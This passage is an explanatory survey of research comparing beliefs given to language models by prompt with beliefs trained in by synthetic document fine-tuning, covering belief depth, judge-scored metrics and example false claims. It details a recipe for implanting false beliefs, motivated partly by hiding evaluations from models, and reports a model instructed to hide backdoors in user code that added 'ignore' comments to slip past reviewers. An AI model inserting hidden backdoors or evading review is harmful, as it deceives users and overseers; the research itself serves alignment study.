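# How deeply language models hold beliefs given in a prompt or conversation, compared with beliefs trained in by fine-tuning

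## What it means for a language model to hold a belief deeply

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. People can get a model to assert something false, or to take a moral stance it did not take before, by giving it text to read, such as an instruction, a document or an argument, or by training it further. Both methods often produce the same answer to a direct question. Research on belief depth examines how similar their other effects are. One practical motive for this research is safety testing. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explain in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that an evaluator may want a model to believe that nobody is testing it, so that it behaves as it would in ordinary use.

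### Context and weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set them in pretraining, during which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and then adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The pretraining text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. After training, the weights stay fixed, and every conversation starts from them.

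The context is all the text a model reads before it answers, including the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the company that deploys the model), the conversation so far, and the results of tools such as web search. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026), data in the context are held in a temporary state that the model computes afresh while its weights stay frozen, whereas fine-tuning writes the data into the weights. Suppose a system prompt states that Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution. The model may repeat this for as long as the prompt is there. In a new conversation without the prompt, it answers from its weights, which hold the true result, that the amendment failed. Fine-tuning on the false result changes the weights that every later conversation starts from.

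The two routes are closer in mechanism than this suggests. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that in a simple transformer block (the repeated unit of most current language models) the context has exactly the effect of a small change to the weights. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs now in use. Let W be a weight matrix in one layer, z the vector that reaches it without the context, and z_C the vector that reaches it with the context. Then the change

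ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

gives (W + ΔW)z = W z_C. The altered matrix without the context computes what the original matrix computes with it, and a further adjustment to a scaling vector absorbs the rest of the difference. When Goldwaser and colleagues applied such patches to Google's Gemma 3 models and removed the prompt, the models generated the same text as before, apart from small numerical errors. But the patch differs for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the procedure has to recompute it at each step, and the stored weights never change.

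So for a given answer, every context has the same effect as some change to the model's weights. The proof does not show that some prompt can reproduce any given fine-tuning, so experiments are needed to find out how deeply a model can hold a prompted belief.

### Belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

"Belief" here means a stable pattern of answers, reasoning and internal states that fits taking a claim as true. Using the word does not imply that the model has experiences. This usage follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. On their account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps an observer predict what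 the system does. The rival view, representationalism, requires some internal structure that expresses the proposition, such as a sentence in a language of thought. Smith and colleagues hold that such a structure may be enough for belief but is not necessary.

Some writers object to saying that language models have beliefs at all. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that digital electronics completely explain what happens inside a computer, and that this explanation includes no beliefs. But a complete account of a chess program's circuits is compatible with "it is protecting its queen" being the best short guide to its next move. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more carefully that even if a model's words refer to things in the world because of the function those words perform, it does not follow that the model means anything by them. This may well be right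 about the nature of belief, but it does not affect the comparison between prompting and training, which needs only a pattern that two models can show to different degrees.

In practice, a single answer from a language model is weak evidence of a belief. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they already have a fair idea of what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, that its beliefs shift easily with context, and that a model which only converses takes no actions that an observer could check against its words.

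Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the concept predicts anything. They used three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting they took 500 cases and asked a model for 16 outputs per case, namely one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions, some of them bets at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the degree of belief about a case and drives all 16 outputs. For a yes-or-no decision the rule is

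logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and each question has its own α and β. A higher degree of belief can only make "yes" more likely. If the answers had nothing in common, no single number could reproduce them.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, on cases held out of the fitting. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent by chance. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the full estimate's predictive performance, so direct questions are a reasonable place to start, at least when nobody has tampered with the model.

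Another experiment in the same paper bears on whether a belief belongs to the weights or to one instance, meaning the weights together with a particular text in the context, such as a prompt. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then sampled repeated probability estimates after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from which line of reasoning the model had in its context. Text the model had written was therefore enough to change its belief. The cases were all one-off decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and none involved an implanted falsehood. The results support speaking of degrees of belief in capable models, but they do not measure how firmly or widely a model holds a claim.

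### Belief depth and its three parts

For that, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, introduced the notion of belief depth, which Sutradhar and Roger later adopted. It is the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining, and it has three parts:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that bear on it only indirectly.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the claim when it examines its own answer at length, or when someone argues against it.
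- *Internal representation*: the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads and writes, resemble those for true statements. Researchers check this with simple classifiers called truth probes.

Generality alone would overstate how deeply a prompted model holds a belief, because a high score may only show that the model is good at using information in its prompt. A model with the false Kansas story in its system prompt might well warn a patient about the six-week abortion ban that followed the vote in the story, but it can refer to the story as it answers. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that, across various datasets, models generalized better from information in the context than from fine-tuning on the same information. For example, a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail to say who A's son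 is. More varied training text narrows the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

Robustness to challenge doesn't by itself show that a model holds a belief deeply. A model trained to say, falsely, that an abortion measure passed could repeat that answer through any number of challenges and still give the true result when asked to draft a timeline of abortion law. A model could also be robust because it ignores good evidence, which isn't a sign of knowledge. A fairer standard compares how firmly the model holds the belief with how firmly it holds a true fact of similar obscurity.

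Tests of internal representation measure how closely a model's activations for a claim statistically resemble its activations for true statements. A close resemblance does not guarantee that the model will use the claim when it works on a task. Slocum and colleagues also caution that activations for implanted claims may differ because of quirks in the training documents, such as an unusual distribution of words, rather than because the model disbelieves the claims.

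### The implanted-belief rate

The behavioural tests need a score. Slocum and colleagues give a second language model, the judge, two descriptions, one of a world in which the implanted claim holds and one of the real world, together with a question and the tested model's answer. The judge decides which world the answer fits, or marks it as ambiguous. If F answers fit the false world and T fit the true one, then

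implanted-belief rate = F / (F + T).

The rate excludes ambiguous answers. Suppose a test has 50 answers, of which 33 fit the implanted claim, 11 fit the truth and 6 are ambiguous. The rate is 33 / (33 + 11) = 0.75, while the share of all 50 answers that fit the claim is 0.66. But 3 false answers, 1 true answer and 46 ambiguous ones would also give 0.75, so the rate means little without the number of answers it is based on. This matters in practice because models in the study often declined to answer open questions about events after their knowledge cutoff, 20 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 50 percent of the time without any implanted claim.

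Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Slocum and colleagues tell the judge that an answer that never mentions the false events generally counts as fitting the truth if the question is about a claim's consequences, but counts as ambiguous if the question asks for a numerical estimate. Comparing two models on one test is therefore safer than comparing one model across two tests, and either comparison needs the unaltered model's rate as a baseline.

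Sutradhar and Roger use a stricter measure, the share of all answers in which the model acts on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. In one of their tests, the unaltered Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false claim in its system prompt in 30 percent of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. The stricter measure screens out much mere compliance, but it also excludes answers that honestly cite the prompt, even though a person who says where they read something may still believe it.

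### Four classes of claim

An implanted claim has to replace what the model already believes about the subject, and some claims conflict with those beliefs far more than others. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What opposes it in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics, which gives the square |
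| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Before cutoff | Kansas voters approved the 2022 abortion amendment | Reports in the training text that voters defeated it |
| After cutoff | The Assad government in Syria crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing direct, since the training text ends earlier |

The classes are a rough guide to how deeply training will implant a claim. Slocum and colleagues looked for a finer one and found that the probability an unaltered model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted the depth fairly well (r² near 0.6 on most measures). In the after-cutoff class, the true events tended to be surprising, as the fall of the Assad government was, so the false versions looked more likely and the unaltered model often chose them. Training may therefore explain little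 of a high implanted-belief rate in that class.

### The same answer from two models

Developers can give two copies of one model the false Kansas result in different ways. The first copy, the prompted model, has the result in its system prompt. The second, the SDF model, has undergone synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is training on many generated documents that treat the result as fact. When asked how the vote went, both answer that the amendment passed, but they may not hold the claim equally deeply.

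How deeply a model holds a belief matters for values as well as facts. A moral argument in a conversation is also text in the context, while the values a model acquires in training are in its weights. If models give up prompted facts under pressure but keep trained ones, they may just as easily give up a moral stance that a user argued them into, and there may be a limit to how deeply conversation alone can instill a value. Findings about facts don't necessarily apply to values, however. A judge can check an answer about Kansas against what happened there, but many moral questions have no agreed answer, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the things their experiments leave open.

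## Installing the same belief by prompt and by training on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues ran their comparison on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta had already trained for conversation. They implanted each of their 24 false claims separately, with one prompted model and one SDF model per claim. Nine of the claims are egregious, and the other three classes have five each. One after-cutoff claim on the published list, that attackers killed or injured Minnesota state lawmakers in June 2025, may be there by mistake, because the attack did happen.

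### The universe context

Each claim comes with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. The universe context for one subtle claim describes an invented effect in which human traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The supporting details are also invented. They include the effect's discovery by a Dr. Elena Marconi in 2018, an Oxford institute's confirmation of it in 14 million trades, brain scans that revealed the mechanism, and a Swiss hedge fund that used the effect to make its predictions 23 percent more accurate.

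Stating the false claim in a single sentence would leave too many questions unanswered, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, and if so, why. A universe context can answer such questions in advance, and the supporting detail makes the claim more believable. The same text serves as the judge's description of the false world.

### Installing the claim by prompt

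For the prompted models, Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. They tried each one on a test called Context Comparison, in which the prompted model reads the false and the true description and reasons about which is more likely to be true. They used the prompt that produced the most belief in the false description for all their main results. This gives prompting a small advantage, because Context Comparison was also one of the tests used to evaluate the models.

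They also tried two other ways of prompting. The first pasted the universe context into the system prompt. The second, many-shot prompting, did the same and added 20 scripted exchanges between a user and the model. In 8 of these, the user asked about the false claim and the answer agreed with it. In the other 12, the user asked about unrelated matters and the answer was true, which was meant to keep the model truthful in general.

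Among the prompting methods, the best of the 20 written prompts ranked first, many-shot prompting second, and the pasted description last. Slocum and colleagues write in a caption that many-shot prompting "boosts" belief, which fits this ranking if they mean a gain over the pasted description. Many-shot prompting scored below SDF, especially on egregious claims.

Slocum and colleagues also tested mechanistic editing, which directly changes the weights to replace one stored association, such as that between baking a cake and 350°F, with another. It failed to produce coherent beliefs, even when they used many rewordings of each claim.

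### Installing the claim by training

SDF in its present form comes from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, who added a revision step to a pipeline from two earlier projects. Slocum and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. A language model reads the universe context and lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
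2. For each type, it proposes ideas for specific documents.
3. It writes full documents from the ideas.
4. It criticises each draft and revises it once.
5. The researchers put the marker "<DOCTAG>" at the start of each of the 40,000 finished documents and mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
6. They fine-tune Llama on the mixture, with the same next-word prediction task as in pretraining.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction saying that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted the context. With the bug fixed, revision helps only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that a second round of revision didn't help further and sometimes did slight harm.

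Recent versions of the pipeline differ mainly in how they produce variety. For each claim, Sutradhar and Roger have one model write the universe context, six to ten key facts and 18 document types. A second model then combines the types with six styles, three lengths and four stances towards the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing, which allows 1,296 combinations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a larger scheme, with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and 1 to 10 documents per idea. This gives 33,000 ideas and, at an average of 5.5 documents each, about 180,000 documents.

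Training normally adjusts the weights to make every token of a text easier to predict. Slocum and colleagues mask the marker in step 5, so the model reads it but isn't trained to predict it. The model thus learns to produce text about the claim after the marker, and is less likely to produce such text elsewhere. It still shows the belief in tests that leave the marker out. When Slocum and colleagues left the marker unmasked, belief fell, especially on Context Comparison and on questions about the claim's consequences.

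Step 6 does not change all 70 billion weights freely. Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction that is the product of two much thinner matrices. Leaving out a constant factor,

W′ = W + BA.

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Then B has 8,192 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 8,192 columns, where r is the rank of the correction. Slocum and colleagues used a rank of 64, so B and A together contain 2 × 64 × 8,192 numbers, or about 1 million, compared with about 67 million in W.

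Even a rank-1 correction implanted claims strongly after ten passes over the documents, although after one pass it did much less well than a rank-64 correction. Goldwaser and colleagues reproduced the effect of a prompt with patches that also change each weight matrix by a rank-1 correction. Measured by rank, prompting and training can therefore make equally simple changes, although only the trained correction is permanent.

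### The dose

The documents average about 500 tokens, so the 40,000 used to train an SDF model on a single claim total about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to see how many were needed. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, models already scored high on open questions and multiple-choice questions about subtle and before-cutoff claims. Scores for egregious claims and scores on Context Comparison kept rising with more documents.

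In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model saw each one more often. For the more plausible claims, they could use considerably fewer documents without weakening the model's belief. But one egregious claim, that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment and that reviewers then skip it, needed more variety. On open questions, belief in this claim fell from 80 to 50 percent when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000.

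If a system prompt is as long as one of the documents, the SDF model has seen 40,000 times as much text about the claim as the prompt contains. Even the smallest amount of training text at which belief usually appeared is 2,000 times as long as the prompt. Changing a model's answers by prompting therefore takes far less text, since one prompt can do what 500 training documents usually cannot. But the model has the whole prompt available each time it answers, while a training document affects its answers only through a slight adjustment to the weights.

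### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude improve one feature at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each raised belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Before training, the Llama model rated the documents for many claims as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

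Belief stayed about the same when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the finished documents to mention only well-known real people and institutions, only invented but believable ones, or none at all. Repetition and agreement among the documents mattered far more than their apparent sources. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, most clearly on Context Comparison, where the descriptions are themselves technical. But that rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the missing jargon may not be the cause.

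Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety among the documents by changing the number of distinct instructions for generating them while keeping the total at 40,000. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the claim to something else. A developer who checked only direct questions would miss the difference. The result also suggests that "fine-tuning" is too broad a category to compare with prompting, since the depth of the trained belief depends on how varied the documents are.

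Synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well, provided that the model was trained on both the user's words and the assistant's. Belief was weaker when the model was trained only on the assistant's words, which is the usual practice. Plain explanatory text, not written as an article or report, also worked less well than documents, even with the same number of tokens.

How well training implants a claim depends as much on the claim itself as on the text. Slocum and colleagues found that the unaltered model's probability for the false option predicted success fairly well. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less. When choosing claims for such an experiment, the probabilities behind a model's answers are therefore a better guide to how well training will implant a claim than the model's stated opinion of it.

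In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, and the largest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models believed them very strongly. But these are 2025 models. Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with models of 7 to 27 billion weights, expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing when a claim conflicts with it.

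### Checking that the claim took hold

Before testing how deeply a model holds a belief, researchers need to know that the model has acquired it. Slocum and colleagues use three checks for this, all from Wang and colleagues, who called one of them Generative Distinguish.

| Check | What the model receives | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Ended Belief | An open question about the subject | An answer that the judge matches to the false description |
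| MCQ Distinguish | A multiple-choice question with one true and one false option | Choosing the false option |
| Context Comparison | The false and the true description together | Concluding that the false one is more likely to be true |

Context Comparison is the hardest test, because it alerts the model that the claim may be false and gives it time to reason. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scores on it were highest for after-cutoff claims, lower for before-cutoff claims and lowest for egregious ones. After SDF on the false law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used an inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked the correct law when it read the two descriptions side by side.

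Wang and colleagues also found a case in which a claim affected a model's actions even though the model rejected it on reflection. They instructed a model to hide backdoors, meaning secret ways in, in the code it wrote for users. They then used SDF to implant the claim that human reviewers always skip code under an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments to its code, even though it scored close to zero on Context Comparison. Putting the claim in the system prompt led to the same behaviour without training. A claim can therefore influence behaviour despite a low Context Comparison score, and this influence isn't enough to show that the model believes the claim.

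The test also means something different for each kind of model. An SDF model has to compare two texts with what its weights hold. For a prompted model, the test adds a description of the real world to a context that already supports the false one, so the model has to choose between conflicting texts, and its weights can favor the true one.

The main criticism of these checks is that a model can pass them by role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post, reports an attempt to repeat the results with a false claim about honey spoiling. The author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents for three passes and got scores roughly matching those of Wang and colleagues for egregious claims. The author then tried a prompt with ten examples, each pairing an absurd statement in a system prompt, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first president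 of the United States, with an answer that went along with it. Given this prompt, the model without fine-tuning outscored the SDF model on all of Wang and colleagues' checks. When simply told to pretend the claim was true, it scored 100 percent on every check.

Twelve of the 20 scripted answers in Slocum and colleagues' many-shot prompt were true, whereas all ten examples in the honey experiment showed the model accepting whatever its system prompt contained. The honey examples therefore demonstrated a rule for answering, which the model unsurprisingly followed when the next system prompt was about honey.

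The author concludes that a check gives a false positive if a prompted model passes it, because putting a claim in a prompt does not make a model believe it. That is a reasonable working assumption for validating SDF, but not for comparing SDF with prompting, because it rules out in advance that text in the context could produce a belief. The pretend instruction supports the criticism better, because it explicitly tells the model to play along. Models given that instruction score perfectly, which shows that direct questions can establish only that a model answers as if the claim were true.

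Smith and colleagues reach a similar view about claims trained into a model. Training on a claim doesn't by itself prove that the model believes it, because an SDF model can also play a role, or hold a claim in one setting and not in another. Researchers therefore have to test its belief just as they would test any belief of an unaltered model.

### Side effects of training

Training on thousands of documents about one subject makes a model bring that subject up too often, which Slocum and colleagues call increased salience. One of their before-cutoff claims was that a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked how the agency evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model trained on this claim offered Relyvrio as a recent example, with an invented result from its clinical trials.

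Slocum and colleagues told SDF models that they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was. Models trained without the web pages and the marker sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about equally often when told that the information was true. They evidently named the subject because it was prominent, not because they had recognised it as false.

SDF also leaves traces in the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after SDF and took the average difference in its activations. Although the samples had nothing to do with the claim, the difference encoded words related to it. Adding more of this difference to the trained model's activations made it write text like its training documents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces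 in Activation Differences*, found such traces after other kinds of narrow fine-tuning too.

Mixing in web pages reduced salience, and the masked marker reduced it further, with little loss of belief. Training on fewer documents also lowers salience, but it weakens belief. The final SDF models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the unaltered model. They also often revealed the claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because the documents contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web text.

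Salience could distort the comparison with prompting. If a model trained on synthetic documents mentions the implanted claim in a loosely related task, it may be applying the claim as knowledge, or training may just have made it more likely to bring up the subject. A high implanted-belief rate is stronger evidence of belief if the model leaves the claim out where it is irrelevant.

Researchers who use SDF for safety tests sometimes want more salience, because the model recalls the claim when asked but ignores it when working on a task. They may then deliberately leave out the marker and the web pages, or write documents that resemble the task. The documents can also be repetitive because the generating model tends to reuse names and phrases, so it helps to read a small batch and correct the instructions before producing thousands. Because the documents aren't formatted as conversations, some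 models trained on them no longer end their answers properly and continue into unrelated text.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that SDF on a single false claim made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, although its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite, and recorded the probability of the answer "real". A model might therefore accept a false claim because it has become more credulous overall, without having integrated that particular claim into what it knows.

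### Combining prompt and training

When Slocum and colleagues gave their SDF models a system prompt for the same claim the models had been trained on, belief rose slightly for subtle and before-cutoff claims but fell significantly for egregious ones. A possible reason is that arguing explicitly for an absurd claim draws attention to its absurdity, which the training documents had not done.

Sutradhar and Roger combined prompting and training in another way, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained a single model on documents about many facts, most of them false, and put the relevant fact in a tagged system prompt before each document. They then put a false claim that was not in the training data in the tagged prompt and questioned the model as usual. On simple questions, the unaltered Qwen3-8B acted on the claim without citing the prompt in 9 percent of answers. This rose to 65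 percent for a model trained on 100 facts and 86 percent for one trained on 10,000.

The number of documents per fact mattered much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the share was 8 percent for the unaltered model, 21 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. The test claims came from the same generator as the training facts, so the share might be lower for other kinds of claims.

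This complicates the contrast between context and weights. The new claim is present only in the context, as in ordinary prompting, but training has changed how the model uses the context. How deeply a model can hold a prompted claim therefore depends partly on its training, so the results for prompted Llama models can't establish a limit for all models.

### Two limits on the comparison

The first reason for caution is that the SDF model received thousands of times more text than the prompted model, and more varied text. Slocum and colleagues compared the best version they had of each method, which makes sense for a developer choosing between them but does not isolate the effect of where the claim is stored. A closer match would put many of the training documents into the context. Llama 3.3 accepts up to about 128,000 tokens, enough for roughly 250 documents. Some newer models accept a million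 tokens, or about 2,000 documents, which is the low end of the range in which SDF begins to work. The 20 scripted exchanges contain far less text than that.

The other limit is the kind of context the prompted models received. Someone else had written the whole text before the conversation began. Nobody asked for the model's objections and answered them, and the model never argued itself towards the claim. Even in many-shot prompting, the assistant's earlier answers were scripted. This could matter, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's own written reasoning shifts its estimates. The results for prompted models are therefore evidence about assertion in a system prompt, and persuasion over many rounds of conversation needs separate experiments.

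## Testing whether the belief is used in indirect reasoning and tasks

A model can give the false answer whenever someone asks about a claim and still ignore the claim in all its other work. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues test generality with three kinds of question that relate to the claim without stating it. The examples below use one of their egregious claims, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

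| Test | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Carry out a realistic task to which the claim is relevant, given a list of tools and requirements | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Causal implications | Answer a question about something that follows from the claim | Describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries |
| Fermi estimates | Roughly calculate a quantity that would be different if the claim were true | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run |

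Such a question is about something that would be different if the false belief were true, but it doesn't mention the belief. A model that has only learned to repeat "450°F" when asked about baking temperatures has no obvious cue to bring up the number.

### How the judge scores an indirect answer

Answers are harder to grade here than in direct questioning, because a model can go along with the wording of a task without holding the belief. For downstream tasks, Slocum and colleagues instruct the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to count only specific knowledge that the model could not have inferred from the task, and to mark doubtful answers as ambiguous. For Fermi estimates, an answer counts as belief if it includes the claim that professional bakers always use 450°F, but not if it assumes that professionals use more vanilla than amateurs, even though the false description also has bakers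 using a lot of vanilla.

A score can change a lot depending on how the test treats answers that mention neither the false claim nor the true fact. Suppose a model gives 20 answers, of which 8 use the false claim, 2 state the true fact and 10 mention neither. The Fermi rule leaves out those 10, so the implanted-belief rate is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The causal rule counts them as fitting the truth, so the rate is 8 / (8 + 12) = 0.4. A lower score for causal implications therefore doesn't show that they are harder for the model.

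### Results by plausibility class

Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models and SDF models both applied the implanted claims in all three tests, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. On downstream tasks, both prompted and SDF models showed high rates of implanted belief for every class of claim except egregious ones.

Subtle and before-cutoff claims are more informative here than after-cutoff claims, because the unaltered model also scored high on those after the cutoff. But each class has only five claims, so a single claim that failed completely would lower the class average by up to 20 percentage points.

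Some trained beliefs affected models' answers on distantly related subjects. A model trained on the false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The SDF models also succeeded on downstream tasks, even though the tasks look nothing like the articles and textbooks the models were trained on. The experiment with paraphrases showed that this success depends on variety in the training documents.

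### The Fibonacci example

For example, one of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching Fibonacci ratios, an invented effect that the universe context calls "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring". For the Fermi test, Slocum and colleagues asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining behavioural psychology with quantitative finance at major universities in the northeastern United States. The question also asked what had driven demand since 2018, the year of the invented discovery, but did not mention Fibonacci or patterns in prices.

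| Model | Programmes | Students per programme | Tuition per year | Total | Uses the invented theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | About $66 million | Yes |
| Prompted | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23 million | Yes |
| Mechanistically edited | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | About $23.4 million | No |

The SDF model explained the demand for these programmes by citing the invented brain scans of traders and the hedge fund whose predictions had become 23 percent more accurate. The prompted model gave the theory as a reason for the growing interest in them. The mechanistically edited model gave ordinary reasons, such as employers' demand for interdisciplinary skills and the growth of related degrees in data science.

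The evidence of belief is the use of the theory, not the total. The prompted and edited models reached almost the same total, although only one of them used the theory. The SDF model's total is higher mainly because its estimate used larger guesses for class sizes and added $12.7 million for research partnerships, neither of which follows from the theory. A total could become evidence if researchers collected many estimates from the unaltered model and found that the implanted claim shifted them in the direction it predicts.

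Even the SDF model's use of the theory could result from increased salience, since a question about tuition revenue is only loosely related to where traders place their orders.

The downstream task for the same claim was to improve a trading algorithm. The task description nearly gave the claim away by mentioning that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around certain "retracement levels". These are prices at which some traders expect a trend to pause or reverse, and real traders often calculate them from Fibonacci ratios. A model could therefore mention Fibonacci without using the implanted claim, so only the claim's invented details show that a model used it. The edited model listed the Fibonacci levels in its design, but Slocum and colleagues don't count this as using the claim. The SDF model and the prompted model both cited Dr. Marconi's invented research and built her theory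 into their code.

### Why these tests cannot separate prompting from training

The third question about the Fibonacci claim asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The prompted model and the SDF model gave nearly the same answer, often in the same sentences, so a reader could not tell which model had the claim in its prompt. Both recommended the courses and cited the same invented researchers, hedge fund and study of 14 million trades.

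The prompted model has the claim in its context while it reasons, whereas the SDF model has to recall the claim from its weights without being asked for it. The same score is therefore stronger evidence of belief in the SDF model, since the prompted model may only be good at using its context.

The judge's instructions do not solve this problem. They tell the judge to consider whether the model could have written its answer without real knowledge of the subject, but the judge receives only the two descriptions, the question and the answer. It can therefore detect details copied from the task, but not those copied from the system prompt.

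The universe context also makes some of the questions easier. It includes the claims that trading firms use the theory and that it makes their predictions more accurate, so a model that mentions this when asked about finance courses is repeating a stated consequence rather than inferring it. This applies to both prompting and fine-tuning, because the training documents come from the same description. Questions whose answers appear in neither the prompt nor the documents would test reasoning better.

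The tests can still rule out methods that don't produce deeply held beliefs. Mechanistic editing fails them because the edited model ignores the claim in related tasks. But when two methods both pass, their scores don't show which one produced the deeper belief.

Sutradhar and Roger ran the same three tests on Qwen3-8B, with 25 false claims and 22 questions per claim, and did not count answers that cited the prompt as their source. The ordinary prompted model scored near zero because its answers almost always cited the prompt. The prompt-conditioned SDF model, trained on documents about many other claims, scored close to ordinary SDF models on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except on after-cutoff claims, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. On downstream tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than the ordinary SDF models.

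These questions are often less indirect than those of Slocum and colleagues. For the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, one Fermi question is how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. For the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, another question is how many years separate the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account". That phrase encourages the model to rely on its prompt, but the judge still counted the answer as belief without citation.

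Sutradhar and Roger also added short question-and-answer examples to the training data, with answers that simply followed the false claim. This did not raise the belief rate. They attribute this to the lack of reasoning in the examples, which gave the model no practice in using a claim for anything else.

### Transfer across languages

Slocum and colleagues also translated their direct questions about the claims into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The SDF models had seen the claims only in English documents, but their implanted-belief rate was the same in these languages as in English. A model that had only memorised English phrases would have had a lower rate in the other languages.

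The prompted models' rate didn't change either. This is less surprising, because they only had to read an English prompt and answer in another language. The translated questions asked about the claims directly, so the experiment shows that a belief doesn't depend on the language of the question, but it doesn't test whether the model applies the belief to other subjects.

### Whether training shifts neighbouring claims

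The three tests examine what a model writes. Another way to measure generality is to look for changes in how the model represents related statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, does this for two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. The author trained each model separately on documents for three false claims: the one about baking cakes, one about a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and one about the results of mathematical expressions depending on location.

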